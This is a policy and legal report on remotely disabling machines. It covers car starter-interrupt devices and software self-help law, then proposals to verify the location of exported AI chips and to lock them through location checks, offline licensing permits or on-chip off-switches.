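Lawsuits have mostly won owners money rather than restored their machines, and they have been slow. Norwegian Tesla owners waited seven years for their money. The CFPB won a judgment over USASF's wrongful disabling of cars, but by then the company was bankrupt, and the borrowers had long since got their cars running again or lost them. David Rasmussen's suit against Tesla is the most likely to have restored function. About seven months after he sued, and well before the settlement, Tesla released an update that returned the lost battery capacity, though it may have been planning the update anyway.

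Few borrowers go to court. GBH's *Your car won't start. Did you make the loan payment?* (2014) reported that Tom Hudson, the industry lawyer, had seen fewer than ten lawsuits over starter-interrupt devices since the late 1990s. A borrower who can't make a car payment usually can't pay a lawyer either, so the small number of lawsuits isn't good evidence that the devices cause little trouble. According to Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago car dealer, lender deactivated cars with 'kill switch'*, Tracey Calhoun and Venancio Orozco lost their jobs in spring 2020 and then the use of their cars, and a legal advocacy clinic brought their case against a Chicago dealer and lender.

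## When may a seller lawfully disable a machine?

Whether a seller may lawfully disable a machine depends mainly on whether the buyer has defaulted, but also on whether the machine is for business or household use and on where the buyer lives. Lawyers call it electronic self-help when a seller or creditor enforces its claim by disabling the product without going to court. US courts have seldom had to decide when a lender may disable a car, because few borrowers sue. Atta-Krah found no state court that had ruled directly on the question by 2016.

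### Revlon's warehouses

In October 1990 the cosmetics company Revlon told Logisticon, a small Californian software company, that it wanted to cancel a $1.2 million contract for warehouse software and would withhold payments until Logisticon fixed the software's faults. A week later, in the early hours of 16 October, Logisticon connected to Revlon's computers by telephone and disabled the software. A few hours after that, Logisticon's president sent a fax offering to restore it once the companies had agreed on payment. Revlon said in its lawsuit that two distribution centres were at a standstill for three days, according to The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990).

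Logisticon described disabling Revlon's software as a repossession, while Revlon called it extortion. Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick* put the disputed bill at $180,000 and the goods that Revlon couldn't ship at up to $60 million, over 300 times as much. The larger figure came from Revlon and overstates its loss, since Revlon could ship most of those goods later. But a seller's leverage depends on what the buyer stands to lose, which can be far more than the debt. The companies apparently settled, so no court decided whether Logisticon could lawfully disable the software or whether Revlon owed the money.

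### Equipment and consumer goods

Section 9-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that every US state has enacted in some version, covers goods that secure a debt. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Secured Party's Right to Take Possession after Default*, a lender may take the goods if the borrower defaults. It may also "render equipment unusable" without removing it, and sell it on the borrower's premises. The lender doesn't need a court order for either if it avoids a breach of the peace.

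The right to disable equipment dates from 1952 and suited heavy machinery that was expensive to move. The Uniform Commercial Code doesn't count consumer goods as equipment, so the right covers a farmer's harvester but not a family car.

Lenders disable family cars anyway. Their lawyers argue that if disabling a car counts as repossessing it, the UCC allows it because nobody breaches the peace, according to Juliet Moringiello's article, which Rubenstrunk and colleagues reprint. Even if it doesn't count as repossession, they argue, it fits the UCC's policy because lenders may disable equipment.

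The second half of that argument is weak, because the drafters allowed lenders to disable equipment but left out consumer goods. The first half is better, but it has a drawback for lenders. A lender that repossesses a car has to look after it and let the borrower redeem it by paying the full balance, and a lender that has only sent a radio command may not want those duties. Moringiello concludes that the uniform text doesn't permit lenders to disable consumer goods. The National Consumer Law Center's *Principles for Laws Permitting Electronic Repossession of Vehicles* (2020) calls this only a possible reading, which courts haven't settled.

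The ban on breaching the peace does little to stop lenders from locking machines remotely. The UCC doesn't define the phrase, and Ohio's courts mostly ask whether the lender's conduct is likely to lead to violence, according to the University of Cincinnati Law Review's *Legal Implications of the Self Repossessing Automobile* (2023). That test suits repossession in person, where an agent who arrives at night with a tow truck may provoke a fight, but a lender who locks a car from another city is unlikely to, even if the driver is stranded.

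Two states have added rules that fit remote locks better. As Atta-Krah explains, Colorado forbids a lender to disable software in the goods if immediate injury to a person or property is reasonably foreseeable, and a lender that does so is liable. In Connecticut, a lender may use electronic self-help only if the borrower has separately agreed to it and the lender gives 15 days' notice first.

### The rules for software

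Connecticut's notice period is the same as the one in the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law for software licences. This comparison uses the text of UCITA in a drafting committee's November 2001 agenda, posted by Steptoe. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted UCITA, and Virginia lengthened the period to 45 days.

The Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help* bans the practice in mass-market transactions. In other transactions, the customer must agree to it separately from accepting the licence. Before disabling the software, the software company must describe the alleged breach to a person the customer has named, then wait 45 days. Even then, it may not disable the software if it has reason to know that this would seriously endanger public health or safety, or gravely harm the public interest in a way that affects people outside the dispute. A customer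 can recover damages for wrongful disabling, sometimes including lost business that the licence excludes from damages.

Under these rules, Logisticon would have had to send its fax at least 45 days earlier. With proper notice, Revlon could have asked a judge to stop the shutdown or moved its warehouses to other software.

Some critics wanted to go further. The agenda records one group's proposal to ban electronic self-help and another proposal to require a court's permission for each use. According to the agenda's commentary, a ban might hurt small software developers. Logisticon's president had similarly said that his company had no remedies left. Logisticon could have sued for the money, but a small company may run out of cash before it wins.

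Virginia's restrictions apply when a company acts because of a breach. According to LegalFix's *Electronic regulation of performance*, they don't cover a limit that operates automatically whether or not anyone has broken the contract. The 45-day rule would therefore apply to a command that stops one customer's program over an unpaid bill, but not to a program that stops on every customer's computer when a one-year licence ends. Software companies thus have a legal reason to prefer expiring authorisations to command locks. However, UCITA generally doesn't cover the software inside a car, so drivers need other protection.

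### Notice, waiting periods and emergency starts

A few states have rules specifically for starter-interrupt devices. The table compares how California's and Nevada's laws as of January 2025 and New Jersey's 2017 law apply to a car loan with monthly payments.

| | California | New Jersey | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must follow the rules | Buy-here-pay-here dealers | Dealers and lenders | Lenders and long-term lessors, but not car manufacturers or their affiliates |
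| Waiting period | None stated, but a first warning 10 days ahead | 10 days in default | 30 days after the missed due date |
| Last warning before disabling | 48 hours | 72 hours, by two methods | 48 hours |
| Use of the car after disabling | 24 hours in an emergency | 48 hours | At least two emergency starts per payment cycle, 24 hours each |

Suppose a borrower misses a payment due on 1 June, and the lender sends each warning as early as it can. A New Jersey lender could disable the car on 11 June. A California dealer that sent its first warning on 2 June could do so on 12 June, but a Nevada lender would have to wait until 1 July. By then most borrowers will have been paid again, so the longer wait separates people who are short of money for a week from people who can't afford the car.

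Before the California Legislature's *AB 265* (2015) amended the state's rule, a dealer had to promise only the 48-hour warning. Now the dealer must also offer a choice of warning methods, and each violation is a misdemeanour with a fine of up to $2,000, according to FindLaw.

Nevada's law, whose text is on FindLaw, is the strictest. It bans using the device to turn off a running engine, which T. Candice Smith told the state's legislators had happened to her. It also limits beeps to 20 seconds and forbids lenders to charge for the device during the loan. Borrowers can't sign these protections away. Disabling a car counts as "constructive repossession", so a lender can't claim that it has merely sent a reminder. But the law exempts manufacturers, and that exemption matters more as cars come with their own radios. If Ford or its finance company locked cars over missed payments, as Ford's patent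 application describes, this law wouldn't stop them.

Read literally, the penalty clause in New Jersey's law does not cover creditors who skip the required warnings and waiting periods. *An Act concerning motor vehicle payment assurance devices* makes it an unlawful practice for a creditor to violate subsection (a), but that subsection only bars anyone other than a creditor from installing the devices. The warnings and waiting periods are in subsection (b), which the clause does not mention. A borrower might still be able to argue for a claim under other law.

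Ponsford, a device industry representative, warned in Auto Remarketing's *New Nevada law greatly impacts GPS & starter interrupt usage* that the law might reduce credit for the people who most need it. This is plausible because the Ugandan experiment found that a lock reduced losses on loans. But Nevada's lenders can still use the lock after the first month, so the law should reduce credit less than a ban would.

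When Atta-Krah surveyed the states in 2016, it was unclear in more than half of them whether the devices were legal. Wisconsin's consumer office regarded them as an unfair collection practice. Iowa's officials accepted them if the lender waited 10 days for a default and another 20 for the borrower to catch up.

The National Consumer Law Center wants every state to require lenders to give borrowers 30 days to catch up on payments before disabling a machine. It would also require lenders to report each disabling to the state, including what the borrower owed at the time. Those reports would provide the error rates that lenders have not published.

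### Soldiers, bankrupts and federal regulators

If a person has made a payment on a car before entering active military duty, federal law requires the lender to get a court order to repossess it during their service. Law360's *Starter Interrupters Expose Lenders To SCRA Risks* (2014), written by lawyers at a firm with a car-finance practice, reported no known case on whether disabling the car counts as repossession. It said lenders had good arguments that it doesn't, but advised them to be careful. In one settlement over ordinary repossessions, a bank had to pay $10,000 per borrower plus any equity lost in the car. Nevada's definition of disabling as repossession doesn't determine what the federal statute means, but a servicemember's lawyer would certainly cite it.

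A bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which halts most debt collection and stops creditors from taking control of the debtor's property. A lender that sends a stop command after the filing takes a serious legal risk. In notes for bankruptcy lawyers, Rubenstrunk and colleagues also raise the possibility that merely being able to disable a machine counts as a threat to collect.

A car that the lender disabled the day before the borrower filed for bankruptcy is a harder case. In *City of Chicago v. Fulton* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a creditor who merely keeps property it seized before the bankruptcy doesn't violate the stay's ban on exercising control over it. A lender might argue that leaving a lock in place is just as passive. A lender whose device needs a new code each month might say the same about not issuing the next one, though the borrower would reply that withholding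 codes is how the lender collects the debt. The court left open whether keeping the property could violate other parts of the stay.

For everyone else, the main federal protection is a ban on unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Disabling the car of someone who has paid, as USASF did, easily meets all three conditions. The practice is harder to judge when the borrower has missed payments. The injury may be just as large, but the lender will argue that the borrower could have avoided it by paying and that the lock made the loan possible. The borrower's best reply is that the lender could give notice and allow emergency starts and still keep most of that benefit.

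Enforcement has become less certain. In 2015 the CFPB gained the power to inspect non-bank car lenders that make at least 10,000 loans a year, which it estimated to be about 34 companies, according to Atta-Krah. Most small dealers fall below that threshold. In 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB cut back its inspections and dropped many lawsuits. The ban is still law, and the FTC can also act against unfair practices by dealers. State attorneys general can enforce the ban too, so a borrower's protection in 2026 depends even more on the state.

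### A buyer who owes nothing

A seller can't use section 9-609 against a buyer who has paid in full, because there is no default and the security interest in the machine has ended. It needs another source of authority, usually the licence for the machine's software. The buyer of a car owns the battery and the seats but typically has only a licence to use the software that runs them. US copyright law also restricts bypassing the locks that control access to software, as noted in the agenda posted by Steptoe.

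But a seller's right to control copies of a program doesn't obviously include a right to stop the machine that the program runs. A clause that allows updates may not allow one that removes something the buyer paid for. A court would have to read the particular contract, and might refuse to enforce a term that no reasonable buyer would expect.

The buyer could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It covers anyone who knowingly sends code or a command and intentionally causes damage to a computer without authorisation, and damage includes making a system unavailable. A modern car or inverter contains a computer, so the dispute would mostly be about authorisation. A company will argue that the owner gave it by accepting the company's terms. That defence looks weaker for Deye's inverters, since some owners bought them from unauthorised importers and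 may never have agreed to let Deye disable them. A private claimant must normally also show losses of at least $5,000, which a household with one disabled inverter might not have.

The ban on unfair practices is more promising, because an owner who has paid in full can do nothing to avoid the injury. In 2016, FTC staff looked into Nest's shutdown of the Revolv home hubs. They said in their closing letter that they were concerned Nest had caused substantial injury that customers couldn't reasonably have avoided. They took no action, partly because Nest had sold few hubs and was offering refunds. The letter suggests how a regulator might treat a seller that disables a paid-for machine and keeps the money, though it isn't a ruling.

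The European Union's 2019 directive on digital content and services has more specific rules. A company that changes a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised must have a valid reason in the contract, charge nothing for the change and tell the customer clearly. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the customer must get advance notice and can usually end the contract within 30 days at no cost.

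These rules suit a streaming service better than a car. The right to end the contract is worth little to somebody who objects that the company removed a function. Software sold as part of a car generally falls under a separate directive on the sale of goods, which requires the seller to supply the updates that keep the goods as promised. An update that removes a promised feature would be hard to defend under that rule, but the buyer's claim is against the seller and may expire before the manufacturer removes anything.

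### Crootof's case for liability

These claims mostly concern the machine's value. Rebecca Crootof (2019) focuses more on injuries in *The Internet of Torts*, arguing that companies should be liable for the physical harm they could foresee when they remotely alter or deactivate a product.

Suppose a security company disables a family's burglar alarm over a disputed $30 bill, and a burglar gets in and attacks someone. The contract may exclude liability for injuries. The company has probably also told customers in the contract that it can disable the alarm, which weakens a claim that it wrongly interfered with their property. The company will also argue that the burglar caused the injury. If all these defences succeed, the company saves the cost of collecting the $30 and the family bears the losses from the attack. The company then has little financial reason to call the family before disabling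 an alarm.

Crootof proposes that courts limit clauses that exclude liability and treat these contracts as including a promise to interfere only reasonably. She also proposes that they treat unsafe interference as a kind of product defect and broaden what counts as causing an injury. *Remote Repossession* (Crootof, 2024) adds concerns about the risk to third parties and the loss of human contact before a repossession. An agent who comes to repossess a car might notice a child's wheelchair in the back, but an automatic command would disable the car anyway.

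USASF's weak incentive to fix its mistakes supports her point. The CFPB did win its case against the company without any change to the law of injuries, but a regulator is unlikely to sue over one family's burglar alarm.

Another reply is that liability would make products and loans more expensive. Crootof accepts that companies may pass on savings from remote disabling to customers. Under her proposals, though, a lender would pay only for unreasonable interference, so one that gave notice and answered the phone at night should rarely have to pay. Fear of lawsuits might also discourage useful updates. Crootof mentions a 2018 Tesla update that shortened the Model 3's braking distance by 19 feet. A reasonableness test should protect an update like that, but companies can't be sure how a jury will apply the test.

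Moringiello proposes permitting remote disabling in the UCC, with restrictions designed for it. Lenders would then know the rules before they acted, whereas a court hearing an injury lawsuit decides what was reasonable only after someone is hurt. Written rules work best for predictable problems, such as how long a lender must wait after a missed payment. Legislators are likely to miss cases like the burglar alarm, so injury lawsuits could supplement the written rules.

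### A borrower, a second-hand buyer and a holder of looted goods

If the farmer with the diesel irrigation pump stops paying in the third year of her loan, the seller may disable the pump without going to court once she is in default, because the pump is equipment. In most states, the seller need not warn her first. A Nevada driver who misses a payment on a family car gets 30 days before the car can be disabled, a warning, and the ability to start it in an emergency. The farmer has none of these protections unless her contract provides them, though she may lose a crop worth many times the missed payment. The usual justification is that businesses can negotiate their own terms, but a small farm is less able to do so than a large company like Revlon.

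A used car may be disabled because a previous owner still owes money on it. The lender's claim generally follows the car to the new owner, so a buyer should check the title for a lien. If nobody owes money on the car, the buyer's easiest claim is usually against whoever sold it and described its features. Alec, whose driver-assistance packages Tesla removed, could have pointed to the dealership's advertisement. He had no purchase contract with Tesla, which makes a contract claim against Tesla harder, but it also means he hadn't agreed to the removal in such a contract.

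A looter has no right to the machine, so he has little legal basis to object if the seller disables it. In the United States and England, a thief generally can't pass on ownership, so even someone who paid a fair price for one of the Melitopol harvesters would have no right to keep it from the owner. Some other countries protect honest buyers of stolen goods in certain circumstances, so a buyer's rights could change when the machine crosses a border.

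The manufacturer's right to lock the machine still has to come from the owner. If the harvesters belonged to Agrotek, it could lock them itself or ask Deere to do so. But if thieves take a tractor that a farmer has paid for, Deere needs the farmer's permission to lock it, given either at the time or in an earlier agreement. Samsung had a simpler case in South Africa, because it was locking televisions taken from its own warehouse. If it locked a set that someone had bought honestly from a shop, that person would own the set and owe nothing on it, so Samsung could not rely on the looting as its defence.

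## How would remote disabling of AI chips work?

A company that ends up with a smuggled AI chip has usually paid for it, unlike the looters who took the harvesters in Melitopol. The chip is illicit because of where it is or who owns it, so anyone who wants to disable it must first learn its location or owner.

AI chips are processors that do the enormous numbers of simple, simultaneous calculations needed to train and run large AI models. Data centres link thousands of them together. US companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the AI chips sold abroad. Since 2022 the US Department of Commerce has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China and some other countries. According to C4ADS (2026), an American research organisation, states want a lead in such chips for geopolitical and technological advantage.

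Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied how to track exported chips. An interview about its work, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the total by the end of 2025 was between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents", with a median of 660,000. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of Nvidia's H100 chip, and newer chips count as more than one, so the two estimates may be compatible. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and anything above that is inferred smuggling that nobody has detected.

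China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large fits the other evidence of smuggling.

### Finding a chip and stopping it

An AI chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that uses it, and smugglers can divert it at any of these sales. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had reportedly imported at least 136,000 of its chips, and could find only about 86,000. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia visited more warehouses and later said it had identified substantially all of the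 chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Even if none were smuggled, Nvidia needed more than one round of visits to account for them.

Smugglers can also fool the visitors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro. They allegedly set up non-working replicas of servers, with serial-number stickers, to stand in for real ones that had already gone to China.

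Location verification would do some of this checking remotely. It would improve the record of which chips to disable, but the chips would keep running whatever the result.

Stopping a chip is easy if the authorities know where it is and can get into the building. The data centre's operator can cut the power, and outsiders could confirm this from the site's electricity use, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A built-in lock is therefore useful mainly for chips that US officials can't reach, such as those already in China.

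Location checks also can't detect when Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Megaspeed rented servers in South-East Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. In November 2026 the US government barred China from renting large quantities of restricted chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). But a rented chip would still pass a location check, because it is where its owner says it is.

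### From delay to distance

GPS seems the obvious way to locate a chip, but satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have faked them with a setup costing about $200, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, prefers to time a message:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
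3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 300*t* kilometres there and back. The distance *d* from the server to the chip is half of that at most, so

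*d* ≤ 150*t* kilometres.

Light is slower in glass fibre, at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the signal travelled only by fibre, the chip is within 100*t* kilometres.

Suppose the nearest server is in Osaka, and a Japanese company says that its chip is in Tokyo, about 400 kilometres away. The table shows what the server's measurements could establish if the chip were in Tokyo, or if the company had secretly sold it to a buyer in Shanghai. The delays come from IAPS's example, doubled because the example gives one-way times.

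| Where the chip really is | Round trip | Farthest it could be, by fibre | Farthest it could be, by any means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 9.33 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

If the chip is in Tokyo, the distance limit based on the speed of light in fibre rules out China. The limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum narrowly fails to, because Shanghai is only about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka. A server in Tokyo would settle the question, since a round trip of 2 milliseconds would place the chip within 300 kilometres of the server, however the signal travelled.

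If the chip is in Shanghai, the server can't rule out either China or Tokyo. Slow replies are common even from honest owners because internet traffic takes indirect routes. IAPS cites an average round trip of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a chip that replies this slowly could be up to 53,400 kilometres away, which is more than the distance between any two places on Earth.

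After experiments with real delays, IAPS thought the vacuum limit might fail to clear more than half of the chips that are where they should be. That may be acceptable if the regulator's next step is to write to the owner, but not if it is to disable the chip.

Cheating is possible but takes some effort. A smuggler can't fool the server by forwarding its message from Tokyo to Shanghai and back, because that slows the reply. A private fibre line avoids the internet's detours, so it could make a chip look closer if the server's estimate allows for ordinary internet delays. IAPS puts the rent for such a line between Gdansk in Poland and Kaliningrad in Russia at $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Radio and laser signals travel faster than light in fibre, so they could defeat a limit based on fibre speed, but no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum. Someone who extracted the chip's secret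 key wouldn't need a faster link, because a computer in Tokyo could reply in the chip's place.

The smuggler can also leave the chip disconnected. A chip in a crate or a warehouse can't reply, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, so the method can't detect a diversion during shipping.

### What CSET found

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) judged five kinds of methods for locating chips by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timing messages and sending inspectors passed. GPS, inventory software, video inspections and mailing chips to an inspector all failed on security.

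CSET's researchers compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than message timing, Tavenner reports. This is good evidence for the ranking, though all the scenarios share the assumptions of one model. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up the leads, because a late reply doesn't show what is in the building.

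CSET concluded that the system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for developing the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Megaspeed's chips cost about $34,000 each, so even the highest yearly figure is less than the price of 400 chips. Investigating the leads would cost more.

CSET expects location checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. The report also warns that location verification has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

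CSET recommends that one organisation keep track of where every chip should be, even after several resales. It wants an independent company, certified by the Department of Commerce, to run the servers, because a chipmaker would have a conflict of interest in reporting its own customers.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia has already built software that can estimate which country a chip is in. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes it as an optional update that uses the chips' security features and times their communications. It works only if the data centre's operator installs it.

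The software doesn't let Nvidia stop a chip. In Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, Nvidia says that the data it receives is "read only", so its servers can't write anything back to the chip. Nvidia also says that its chips have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. It describes its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, which is now generally available, as a tool for keeping an inventory, spotting faults and checking cryptographically that the chips are genuine and unaltered.

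A smuggler wouldn't install software like this, but an honest owner could use it to prove that a chip isn't in China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended using location verification this way. To catch smugglers, a government would have to make every owner take part and then investigate the chips that stopped responding. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks but not a kill switch, according to the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

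### Three designs for stopping a chip

Researchers have discussed a command lock in the chip's firmware, permits checked by the firmware, and permits checked by the chip's circuits. Both kinds of permit are forms of expiring authorisation.

| Design | What exists today | What is missing | Who would hold the keys | With no outside connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command lock in firmware | Chips that accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer | Firmware that can receive a stop message | The manufacturer, a regulator or both | The chip keeps running |
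| Offline licensing in firmware | The same, plus protection against installing old firmware | A permit check, a usage meter and perhaps more secure memory | A regulator for the permits, the manufacturer for the firmware | The chip runs until its stored permits are used up |
| Off-switch in the circuits | Standard components for building it | A new chip design | One regulator, or several who must agree | The chip runs until its permit is used up or the power goes off |

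A command lock would need the least new engineering, but it would work poorly on smuggled chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, rejects it because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded, disconnected chips in unknown places. A smuggler who knows about the lock can keep a whole data centre off the internet and still train AI models in it.

IAPS mentions "region locking", in which a chip would stop working if it couldn't verify its location. The chip's authorisation would expire unless it kept passing the location check, so a smuggler couldn't avoid the check by disconnecting the chip. The chip would need a reliable clock to measure the time since it last passed. It would also stop working for honest owners if its replies were too slow, which could affect a large share of them if the test used the speed of light in a vacuum as its limit.

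### Offline licensing, step by step

Two reports from January 2024 proposed offline licensing: one by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, and one by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers at CNAS. Petrie (2024) then worked out a minimal version that a firmware update might add to existing chips. Besides its allowance of clock cycles, each permit contains the chip's identity number and a permit number. The regulator signs it with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. The chip then follows these steps:

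1. When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for a permit.
2. It checks that the identity number is its own, that the signature is genuine and that the allowance makes sense (it can't be negative, for example).
3. It checks that the permit number is higher than any it has used before.
4. It records the permit number, so that nobody can use the permit again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. As the chip runs, the meter counts down. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step. If it finds no valid permit, it displays an error message and does no more work.

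Petrie's example permit allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for such a chip, that lasts a little under seven days. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes counting calculations instead, so that nobody could complete a very large training run without asking for permission to do more of them. It calls this a "pause button" because an international body could slow AI development everywhere by not renewing permits.

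Reuse is hard to prevent if the owner can rewrite the memory that records used permits, because the owner can then restore an earlier copy and use an old permit again. To prevent this, Petrie would use tiny on-chip fuses, each of which can change only once, but guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip has 100 and each permit uses one, each permit must last at least 18 days to cover a five-year life. Restarts use up more fuses, because the chip loses the unused part of its permit when it is switched off. Longer permits would save fuses but let smuggled chips run for longer.

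Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it needs a permit, and the regulator could sign a permit valid only for that number. The chip then needs no record of old permits. But the owner can't obtain permits in advance, so every renewal depends on reaching the regulator and getting a reply.

A data centre without an outside connection could work almost normally with stored permits, since the operator could carry them in on a disk. The operator might also hoard them. Petrie suggests that the regulator should issue more only after receiving signed evidence from the chips that they have used the old ones.

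### Could it work on chips already sold?

According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 accepts only firmware with the right signature and can block a return to older versions. Petrie inferred in 2024 that the H100 had the essential security features, although he couldn't tell how much secure memory was free. He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, a more robust version six months, and deployment about a year. More than two years later, Nvidia's statements indicate that its chips have no such lock.

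Even if Nvidia wrote the firmware, owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests that governments could compel them to, or that owners who refuse could lose their warranty or access to easier approval for future purchases. These measures would not persuade smugglers in China to install it, so the chips already there would keep working. A firmware lock would mainly affect new chips shipped with it installed.

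The lock would also depend on every version of the firmware being secure. If one signed version has a flaw, anyone whose chips still accept that version can keep exploiting it, even after Nvidia releases a fix. Because such a bypass can be reused, it is worth developing for large numbers of machines.

A smuggler could also attack each chip physically. Petrie thought this might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. The Berlin researchers' attack on the AMD chip in a Tesla took only about $100 of electronics, though an H100 may be much better protected. But a locked AI chip is worth little for parts, so at $34,000 a chip, a smuggler could afford to spend thousands of dollars unlocking each one.

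The regulator's private key needs strong protection, because anyone who stole it could issue unlimited permits. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each permit, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. The manufacturer's key matters just as much, because the manufacturer uses it to sign the firmware that contains the permit check. Even if chipmakers had no role in licensing decisions, they could release firmware without the check, and so could anyone who stole their key or bribed the right employee.

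The simplest way to evade offline licensing is to lie to the regulator. A company that has shipped its chips to China can claim they are still in Malaysia and forward the new permits to China. Muhammad Fahd unlocked AT&T phones in much the same way, through the carrier's own system. A regulator would need inspections or location checks to catch the lie. It could then withhold new permits, and the chips would stop when their current ones ran out, without the regulator having to reach them.

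### An off-switch in the circuits

Petrie (2025) proposes removing the single point of failure by scattering thousands of "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling a small piece of essential circuitry, such as a part that adds numbers or routes data. Each block has its own meter showing its remaining allowance, which starts at zero when the power comes on. To get an allowance, the block generates a random 128-bit number, and the authoriser returns a permit signed for that number. When the allowance runs out, the circuitry controlled by that block stops working, and the chip's calculations come out wrong.

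Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, only 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The public key is part of the wiring, so new firmware can't replace it, and the chip holds no secret to steal.

An attacker would have to disable the blocks one by one without damaging the circuits beside them. Suppose each attempt succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, and the chip works only if all 10,000 succeed. The chance of unlocking a chip is then 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000, so the attacker would ruin thousands of chips for each one unlocked.

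This calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but a weakness in the cryptography or a stolen signing key would unlock all the blocks at once. Petrie therefore recommends mixing blocks of different designs, including some that use no cryptography, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

If somebody destroyed every copy of the authoriser's signing keys, the chips would stop permanently, and no update could restart them. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places. Firmware locks avoid this danger if the manufacturer can replace the key.

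This design would be harder for an isolated data centre to use than stored permits. The chips have to send out their random numbers before anyone can sign a permit, and the meters return to zero whenever the power goes off. After a power cut, none of the chips would work until the operator had carried the numbers out and the permits back in. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data, presumably per chip, which would be about 1 gigabyte for a data centre with 100,000 chips. The operators of a secret facility might reasonably worry that other data could leave with it. Permits that last for days would give a data centre time to deal with a broken network connection, but wouldn't help after a power cut.

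No chip on the market appears to have these blocks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls enforcement built into hardware "largely theoretical" and treats the time needed to develop it as a central unsolved problem. A chipmaker would have to agree to add the blocks, test that a faulty block wouldn't stop a legitimate customer's chip, and let outsiders inspect the design and samples of the finished chips. That would take years, and chips without the blocks would remain in use for years after that.

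## What do the earlier cases say for and against disabling AI chips?

The United States does not require AI chips to have a remote lock. Congress has mostly argued about a smaller step, the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where exported chips are. Supporters say the bill rules out kill switches, and critics say it opens the way to them. Who is right depends partly on the version, because the wording has changed since 2025. (The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, despite its name, concerns AI models, not chips.)

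### How the bill's wording changed

AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces the original House bill of May 2025. The bill would have given the Department of Commerce 180 days to require location checks on advanced AI chips before export. Commerce would also have had to study further measures, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and then require any it judged appropriate.

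The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that the study could lead to a kill switch or deliberately degraded performance. The critics were right about this version of the bill, because a remote lock is an obvious way to modify a chip's functionality. At least one supporter seems to have wanted such a lock. According to Wccftech's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce Chip Security Act*, Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who helped to start the bill, spoke of a "kill switch" that could make chips useless if they ended up in China.

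The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revision dated 15 July, added that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also seems to have deleted the study of ways to modify smuggled chips.

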